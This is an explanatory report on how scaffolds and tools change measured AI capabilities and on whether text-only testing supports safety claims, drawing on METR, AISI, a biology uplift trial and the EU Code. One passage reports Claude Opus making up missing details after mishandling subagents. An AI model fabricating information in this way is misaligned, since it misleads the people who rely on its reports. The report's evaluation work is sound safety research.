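In March 2024 METR published an experiment on two ways to get more from a trained model: training it further to follow instructions (post-training) and improving its scaffold. The researchers assembled 195 moderately difficult tasks, such as building a small web service, repairing a faulty server or answering questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. Every agent could run shell commands and Python.

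With the simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR reports a 26-point increase, presumably calculated from unrounded scores, and found that replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold had about as large an effect.

The researchers then improved the scaffold around the June version in three stages. They switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. Finally, they had the agent write eight candidate actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, and the 8-point difference was not statistically significant.

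METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders can't easily raise a model's abilities dramatically once its developer has trained it competently. It still expected substantial room for improvement and listed reasons its figures could be wrong in either direction. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so its 5% is probably too low and the 26 points too high. It had also kept some groups of tasks only if a GPT-4 Turbo agent solved at least one, which favors tasks where agents of that period differ. On the other hand, METR could train the model only through OpenAI's public service, without its weights. The tasks also resembled work OpenAI had probably already optimized the model for, so a more dangerous skill might have had more room to improve.

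In METR's March 2024 results, the scaffold work added less than a change of model did, and post-training added about as much as a change of model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites METR's 2024 work as showing that differences in elicitation are much larger than differences between model versions, but these results don't support that.

The experiment shows little about the models of 2026, whose developers train them to work in an agent loop. Such training could reduce what outsiders gain by building a better scaffold, or it could make a model better at using one.

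### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace tested this on newer models by running five of them in three scaffolds on the same GAIA questions. He used 53 questions from the easiest of GAIA's three levels and 86 from the middle level, with three attempts at each. The questions require browsing, reading files and combining facts over several steps. The scaffolds were:

- ReAct, an ordinary agent loop
- a team of three roles, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts and a rater reviews the progress
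- a planner that writes a complete plan without using tools, followed by an executor that starts afresh with the plan

The same model played every role. Starace published his hypotheses before collecting data, including one that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models.

The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. Some runs with Claude models stopped because of a fault in Anthropic's API, so the gap for those models depends on whether those runs count as failures.

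| Model | Level 1, faulty runs count as failures | Level 1, faulty runs left out | Level 2, faulty runs count as failures | Level 2, faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with the team of three roles, which multiplied its odds of success by about 4. On the easier questions, excluding faulty runs, the gap shrank steadily from Haiku, the smallest Claude model, to Opus, the largest. A ceiling effect may explain much of that decline, because Opus already scored 83% with ReAct, close to the highest score of any model. On the harder questions, the gap did not shrink between Haiku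 and Opus.

This result shows that the elicitation gap doesn't necessarily close as models improve, but it doesn't establish that the gap grows. GPT-5.5, also among the strongest models in the study, hardly depended on the scaffold at either level. The difference seems to come from how each company trains its models, or from how well the scaffolds happened to suit them.

The ReAct baseline did not have the same tools as the other two scaffolds, which directly affects the 28 points. All three offered a shell and Python, but ReAct had an interactive browser where the others had a search function, and it had no text editor. The other two scaffolds multiplied Opus's odds of success by similar amounts relative to ReAct (3.3 and 3.6, in Starace's statistical model of both levels). Nearly the whole gap for Opus is therefore between ReAct and the other two, and it could come from the tools as easily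 as from the division into roles.

Missing runs also affect the gap. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. For Opus on the harder questions, about a fifth of the runs with each of the two structured scaffolds failed to finish, mostly because of a fault that occurred when the model fetched web pages. The gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures and 28 if they are left out. The lost runs may have been on questions that needed more browsing and were harder than average, in which case 28 is too high. The 14-point figure is too low, because Opus would surely have answered some of the lost questions.

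Finally, Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, although his published plan had it on. A model that reasons at length before acting already does some planning, so a scaffold that adds a planner might help it less. The gaps could be smaller with reasoning on, and many people would use these models that way on hard tasks.

The study includes one clean comparison, between the two structured scaffolds, which had identical tools. Making a separate plan helped Opus on the harder questions but hurt Haiku on the easier ones. With a planner followed by an executor, Haiku answered only 23% of the easier questions correctly, about half its score with its best scaffold.

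On the harder questions, the models made fewer tool calls and wrote less text with the structured scaffolds than with ReAct. They averaged 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct, 9 with the team and 6 with the planner and executor. After a tool error, they still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts with ReAct and 57% with the team. The rater may have caught the errors, but Starace did not test that explanation.

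### Software repair without a controlled comparison

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues report a similar-sized gap in software repair in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with a shell, Python and a file editor, and stopped each attempt after 50 messages. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33%. The best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 62.2% on the benchmark's leaderboard.

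Those 29 points came from many changes at once. The best scaffolds on the leaderboard typically allowed more computation, retried failed fixes and used prompts written for this benchmark. By comparison, the model's October version scored 6 points higher than its June version in the simple scaffold. An evaluator who used only that scaffold would have seen a small improvement and missed most of what people could already do with the model.

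Pimpale and colleagues made a separate forecast from each set of scores. They expected the best model in January 2026 to solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold and 87% in the best one. They expected a score of 90% in March 2026 with strong elicitation and in January 2028 without it, so neglecting elicitation would have made the predicted date almost two years later. On Cybench, where fewer people had worked on scaffolds, the forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%.

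The forecast for simple scaffolds was too low. Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model, solved 74% of tasks with mini-swe-agent. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for the new models that reason at length. Memorized fixes may also have raised the later scores.

Newer models may also need less help from the scaffold in this kind of work. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, mostly for programming, and notes that mini-swe-agent's reported scores are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. This is weak evidence, because the developers report the scores themselves, for different models and dates, but it suggests that a scaffold's length is a poor guide to its quality. The paper also cites an experiment in which a program automatically improved a scaffold, starting with only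 a shell, until it solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified. The improvement came from the scaffold's tools, long-term memory and the software between model and tools, not from changes to the system prompt alone.

### A richer scaffold that lowered the score

Unlike the examples so far, Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, found cases where more elaborate software got less out of a model. They built office and database tasks that get harder as the amount of material grows. In one, the agent must collect the dates of final exams from a course website and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the researchers add courses, announcements and irrelevant messages, up to 256,000 tokens of text.

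Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks when the material was 8,000 tokens long and 34.0% when it was 128,000. At the longer length, the researchers tried several additions to the plain agent loop, including code as action and a memory tool that lets the model save notes in files.

| Model | Plain loop | With a memory tool | With code as action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 44.0% | 49.3% |
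| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.0% | – | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.3% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

Code as action helped all four models, as it had helped every model on E-Bench. The memory tool helped two models and slightly hurt a third. With Anthropic's own version of code as action, Opus reached 49.3%, 9 points more than with the researchers' version. The researchers suspect that Anthropic's version resembles the software Anthropic used to train the model.

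Opus scored only 26.7% in the Claude Agent framework, a full commercial scaffold from the company that makes Opus. The framework can summarize a long history and launch subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. According to Zeng and colleagues, Opus often launched many subagents to collect information about quizzes and assignments without giving them the tools to read it. Opus then had to do the work itself with much of its context used up, and it sometimes made up the missing details.

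Each score at this size comes from 75 tasks, so the 7-point loss amounts to only five or six tasks and could be partly chance. The researchers' account of the subagents makes the loss more believable, and METR found something similar in 2024, when two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than its own simple agent with the same model. The scaffold might well help on programming tasks, which the company also sells it for.

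An evaluator who tested Opus only in the Claude Agent framework would have reported 26.7%. That is a valid but loose lower bound, about half of what the model achieved with Anthropic's version of code as action.

### How the AI Security Institute elicits

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how this government evaluator tries to get better performance from models. Its staff improve prompts, give the model tools such as a command line or the internet, generate several answers and choose the best, and build scaffolds, some of which use several copies of the model that criticize each other. AISI acknowledges that the work is partly a craft and that techniques often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. The GAIA and LOCA-bench results support this.

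AISI wrote a checklist for its research teams to make the work more consistent. Before the main experiment, teams choose a suitable baseline and type of analysis and run a small pilot. They find and fix gross failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try the available prompting techniques before concluding that it can't do something. They must also keep test tasks out of the material used for tuning. Teams also share negative results so that nobody repeats a failed attempt.

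AISI cites research that found elicitation equivalent to increasing training compute five to twenty times, similar to the range Davidson and colleagues reported. Those figures come from older models, and AISI does not publish its own figure in the protocol. The checklist can tighten a lower bound, but evaluators can't use it to decide when to stop, because no test shows that a better scaffold does not exist.

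How much elicitation to do also depends on whose abilities the evaluator wants to estimate. AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and how much computation they can pay for. A score that took weeks of engineering and hundreds of dollars per task shows what a well-funded group could do with the model. A score from a plain scaffold is closer to what an amateur would get, at least until someone publishes a better scaffold.

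Other researchers often report too little to tell which of these cases a score describes. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for academic papers from 2022 to early 2026 that test language models and found 18,574. Among the full texts about reasoning models, only 21% stated whether reasoning was switched on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, not the model tested. The median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. Such a result is a lower bound for an older model, often with no record of what tools it had, so it doesn't show what AI can't do.

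## What do these gains imply for calling a text-only system safe?

A developer can give two reasons for calling a text-only system safe. The test argument is that the model failed dangerous tasks when it could only write, so it lacks the ability to do them. The deployment argument is that the developer released the model without tools, so it can't do the tasks whatever its ability. The test argument is unsound as a general rule, because tools can add nothing or nearly the whole score, and a developer can't tell which from a text-only result. The deployment argument can hold as long as nobody else runs what the model writes. A larger gain from tools weakens the test argument and strengthens the deployment argument, so a developer can rarely rely on both.

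### A low score in a text-only test

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 programs and asks for an input that crashes each one. The model can only write, and it succeeds on 5. The test argument then has three steps:

1. The model solved few of the dangerous tasks by writing alone.
2. A model with the ability to do such tasks would have solved more of them by writing alone.
3. The model therefore lacks the ability.

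Step 2 is the weak step. On the buffer-overflow tests in the Naptime experiment, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 without tools and 1.00 with them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 and 0.21. Anyone who saw only the scores without tools would have judged the two models equally harmless. Similarly, GPT-5-nano repaired none of 100 bugs in one pass but 31 in mini-SWE-agent, though a difficult patch format probably explains much of the zero.

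Step 2 is sometimes true. On PYMATH, five of the seven models gained 1.3 points on average from a code interpreter, and on the legal and financial questions of PRBench an interpreter made no measurable difference. If a model fails tasks like these in text-only mode, that is reasonable evidence that it lacks the ability. But the evaluator needs to know that an interpreter adds little on the tasks being tested, and that the model is not an exception like o4-mini.

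People also tend to drop the condition "without tools" when they repeat a result. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary clinical study of a small model with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. Its abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis, a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and policy papers cite it. They argue that a capability claim that omits the test conditions describes only a testing configuration. They also caution that nobody knows whether a particular result would change on a retest with a stronger model and tools. Likewise, a model that fails a text-only safety test of a dangerous capability might or might not succeed with tools.

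### Correcting the score for the missing tools

A developer could propose correcting the text-only score by adding the gain from a published experiment. The table applies several published gains to a score of 5%.

| Source of the gain | How the gain is expressed | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini on PYMATH (45.1% to 64.4%) | Ratio of success rates, 1.43 | 7% |
| o4-mini on PYMATH | Odds ratio, 2.2 | 10% |
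| o4-mini on PYMATH | Difference, 19.3 points | 24% |
| o4-mini on PYMATH | Reduction in failures, 35% | 38% |
| o4-mini on AIME 2025 (92.7% to 99.5%) | Odds ratio, 15.7 | 45% |
| Naptime's headline result | Ratio, 20 | 100% |
| An experiment that found no gain | Any | 5% |

The first four rows use the same two numbers from the same experiment. If the developer had decided in advance that a model is dangerous at 20%, this model would count as safe on two of the scales and dangerous on the other two. More data would not settle this, because the scales differ in which quantity they hold constant when a tool is used on a new set of tasks.

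The odds ratio also varies. The corrected score is 10% or 45%, depending on which mathematics problems are used to calculate the ratio, and both figures come from one model in one subject. A correction for finding software flaws or planning an attack would also have to assume that a gain measured in one subject and model applies to others.

Correcting a text-only score with a ratio or odds ratio also fails when the score is zero, because 0% stays at 0%. Such a correction would have missed what GPT-5-nano could do as an agent. Adding points would change the score, but published results range from large losses to a gain of 80 points, which gives little basis for choosing how many to add.

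A developer could instead leave a wide safety margin below the danger threshold. GPT-4 Turbo gained 69 points from Naptime with a single attempt. If the margin had to cover a gain that large, even a model with a text-only score of 0% could not be called safe under a danger threshold of 50%. A smaller margin would require guessing which published gain applies. Testing the model with tools reduces this uncertainty, since the largest gain from a better scaffold in the published comparisons was 29 points. Someone else might still achieve a larger gain, but a margin of 30 points is at least usable.

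To adjust a text-only score for tool access without guessing, a developer has to measure how much the same tool improves the same model's score on the same tasks. That requires running the test with tools, after which the developer no longer needs the text-only score as evidence of safety.

### Where a text-only test is enough

A model that passes a test for a dangerous capability using only text has shown that capability, provided it didn't memorize the answers. Developers can therefore start with cheap text-only tests and act if the model passes, but if it fails, they still have to test it with tools.

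A text-only test also measures the right thing when the danger lies in what the model tells a person. METR (2024) excludes models that can't carry out general computer tasks from its example protocol for testing whether AI systems could cause serious harm on their own. It notes that such models could still pose serious risks, for instance by giving technical advice that lets many more people create an engineered pandemic. Evaluators can test the quality of that advice by asking the model for it and having experts grade the answers. Those grades don't measure how much the advice helps a person who tries to follow it, but a laboratory trial has since begun to do so.

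A model can fail a text-only test for reasons unrelated to its ability, even on tasks that a program could do. METR's (2024) guidelines for eliciting what a model can do divide failures into "spurious" ones that are easy to fix, "real" ones with no obvious fix, and trade-offs, where a fix for one task may cause problems on another. Spurious failures include refusing a task on the grounds that a language model can't use the internet, and describing how to do a task instead of doing it, though describing it is often all a model can do in a text-only test. Under the guidelines, evaluators should fix spurious failures and run the task again, or count the run as a success.

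The guidelines also count it as a trade-off when a model with a command line does a calculation in its head, but as a real failure when a model makes errors because mental arithmetic is unavoidable. Removing the command line can therefore turn a mistake that an evaluator might have corrected into evidence that the model is incapable. METR calls the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

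### A model released without tools

The deployment argument concerns what will happen, and a model's ability can be large without affecting it. It has four steps:

1. The dangerous task requires somebody or something to execute an action, such as running a program.
2. The system as released only writes text.
3. Nobody else will execute what it writes.
4. The system therefore can't bring the task about.

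Some dangerous tasks need little execution. For example, o3 found Heelan's Linux flaw by reading code alone, although Heelan had to sort the real report from many false ones.

Step 3 is about other people, and its truth depends on how the developer releases the model.

| Form of release | Who can connect the text to a tool | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The user, by copying text back and forth | Monitor and filter conversations, close accounts |
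| Programming interface | Any customer who writes a short program | Monitor and filter requests, limit access to vetted customers |
| Downloadable model | Anyone with a suitable computer | Almost nothing |
| Stolen model | Whoever holds the copy | Almost nothing |

A programming interface lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive text back. A model never executes anything itself, so the customer's software can run the code the model writes, whether or not the developer offers a tool for this. Gao and colleagues did this with Codex in 2022, and a whole agent like mini-SWE-agent takes only about 100 lines of Python. For a model offered through a programming interface, "released without tools" therefore describes only the developer's product, not what customers have built around it.

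Developers who release a downloadable model cannot control which tools users connect it to. Users can also train the model further for a particular tool or, as Mavrin did with gpt-oss-20b, build a scaffold that suits it. METR therefore advises evaluators to consider that someone may modify a model after it is published or stolen. METR also points out that, even when users cannot access the weights, it is hard to put an upper limit on what many of them might achieve with clever prompts and tools.

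With only a chat window, a person has to run the model's code by hand. If we assume that copying a command, running it and pasting back the result takes one minute, the average attempt in Starace's GAIA experiment would take 22 minutes by hand, because the agents made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt in an ordinary loop. Twenty attempts with Naptime can take 320 steps, or more than five hours. Claude Opus 4.8 used 482 actions per task on OSWorld 2.0, which would take about eight hours by hand, while a skilled person does the median task in 1.6 hours without any model.

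Copying by hand is therefore practical for a single short task but not for searching thousands of programs for flaws. A person can reduce the work by asking for whole programs. Models that acted by writing code took about 10 turns per task on E-Bench, which a person could relay in ten minutes. The lack of a tool limits the scale of misuse more than it limits any single attempt, at least for tasks that consist of running code.

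### People as the executor in a laboratory

Some dangerous tasks require physical work, which nobody can do by pasting text into a computer. The best evidence on how well untrained people carry out a model's instructions in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

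Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

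| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Access to the models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The difference on growing cells just missed statistical significance for all participants but reached it among those who attended nearly every session. People with the models also had higher completion at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that access makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

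The trial gives the deployment argument some support. Hong and colleagues conclude that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps in a physical laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn from video than from text. A person using a model also works like a slow agent loop, carrying out its suggestions and reporting the results. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 40% never uploaded a photograph, so the model often had only a novice's description of what had gone wrong.

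The participants' clumsiness was one problem, but the models also often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials in the DNA task. Working out a sequence is an exact calculation that a program can do, so a model with suitable software might have given the same people better instructions. Hong and colleagues mention that newer biology systems make fewer such errors. They warn against treating their result as a worst case or using it to estimate what happens when developers add scaffolds and tools.

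The trial also had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and surveyed experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27.0% and 12.0%. The actual rate was about 6% in both groups, which gave the trial only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

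Other limits affect how far the result carries over. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also barred participants from getting help from others and gave them only four hours of training in using language models. The models dated from mid-2025, with newer ones added as companies released them during the study. Most importantly for the deployment argument, all the participants were novices. A trained biologist would carry out instructions better and notice more of the model's mistakes, but would also need the model less.

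### Large gains, small gains

The deployment argument is strongest where tools add a lot. A simple measure of the protection is the share of the score with tools that disappears when the tools do:

share withheld = (score with tools – score without) / score with tools

| Model and test | Without tools | With tools | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.71 | 97% |
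| GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-bench Lite | 2.67% | 18.00% | 85% |
| o4-mini, PYMATH | 45.1% | 64.4% | 30% |
| GPT-5, PYMATH | 67.5% | 71.9% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2025 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 5% |

Withholding the tools from GPT-4 Turbo would have removed nearly all of its measured ability to find buffer overflows. This reduces risk as long as the restriction holds, so a developer who can keep a model text-only has a good reason to do so. The 97% figure somewhat overstates the tools' effect, because Naptime also let the model reason at length, which a user can get from a text-only system by changing the prompt.

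The same large gain invalidates the test argument, because the text-only test missed an ability the model has. With small gains, the test argument is stronger, but withholding tools achieves little. If the gain on a dangerous task were as small as on PYMATH, a person who read GPT-5's answers would already have most of what the model could offer.

A model that scores low on a task both with and without tools is safe on that task by either argument, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was on the buffer-overflow tests. An evaluator needs both scores to identify such a model.

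The protection may also shrink from one model to the next. If text-only ability in cybersecurity rises as it did on AIME, a restriction that removed most of one model's ability will remove a smaller share of its successor's ability. Without text-only scores for the strongest models, we don't know how much the protection has already shrunk. The UK's AISI suggests using elicitation experiments to forecast what later models will do. On that view, a model's score with tools today is an early estimate of what a text-only successor may be able to do.

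### What METR's protocol asks for

METR's guidelines require that in any test of dangerous abilities, the model can at least reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and have some way of managing tasks too long for its context window. At the end, the evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Evaluators who had tested only a text-only system could hardly declare this, because adding a command line is one such way.

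The example protocol then compares the result with danger thresholds in four steps. The evaluator runs the tasks, combines the results into one score, adjusts the score for what further training or elicitation might add, and compares the adjusted score with the thresholds. Tasks fall into levels by the time a person needs, where level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes and each later level takes four times as long. If L is the sum of the average success rates at each level, the score in hours is

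H = 4^L / 60

A model that solves every task at levels 0, 1 and 2, and none above, has L = 3 and H = 1.07 hours. If the same model could only write text, it might solve all of level 0, half of level 1 and nothing else, because many of these tasks involve repairing a server or building a working program. With these invented rates, L would be 1.5 and H would be 0.13 hours, or 8 minutes.

The difference matters because METR proposes one hour as a very cautious limit. METR considers it unlikely that holding, using or deploying a model below this limit, or training a successor with up to four times the compute, would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. Removing the command line would bring the model in the example well under the limit without making it less capable.

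METR acknowledges that it has no defensible general rule for converting scores into precautions. Its limit is also of little use for the strongest current models. GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours under METR's strictest scoring rule, though METR calculates that figure differently.

### What the EU Code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed official rules on testing with tools. Its safety chapter is for companies whose models count as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed this would be about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing is voluntary and is one way to show compliance with the Act.

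Signatories have to test with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include adapting the scaffold and tools. Two minimum requirements bear directly on text-only systems:

- The tests must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study.
- The tests must match the expected use of the model, including equivalent scaffolding or tool access. Expected use covers integrations that the company plans or is considering, and those it knows people already use with similar models, unless it can exclude a similar use of its own.

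These requirements seem to leave little room for testing a model only in text. People commonly connect similar models to shells and interpreters, and a company that sells API access can't easily rule out the same use of its model. A company that offers only a chat window has a better case under the second requirement, but its tests still have to match what a misuser could do by running code by hand. The Code also lists access to tools among the possible sources of systemic risk.

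The European Commission's text sets no numerical safety margin. Companies must choose one appropriate to the risk, taking into account that their tests may not have elicited the model's full capabilities, that the model may improve after the test, and that people may get around the safeguards. Withholding tools would be such a safeguard, so a company that relies on it has to consider how it might fail.

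Developers' practices varied in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies had published about elicitation with the Code's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported using tools in their cybersecurity tests, but only Anthropic reported using them in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The comparison found no mention of elicitation by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have tested with tools without reporting it, but outsiders could not tell whether a low score reflected the model's limits or inadequate testing.

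The Code would make this easier to check. Signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a report that describes how they elicited the model's abilities, justifies the safety margin, and names the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If a company calls a model safe because it only writes text, one of those conditions is someone connecting the model to a shell.
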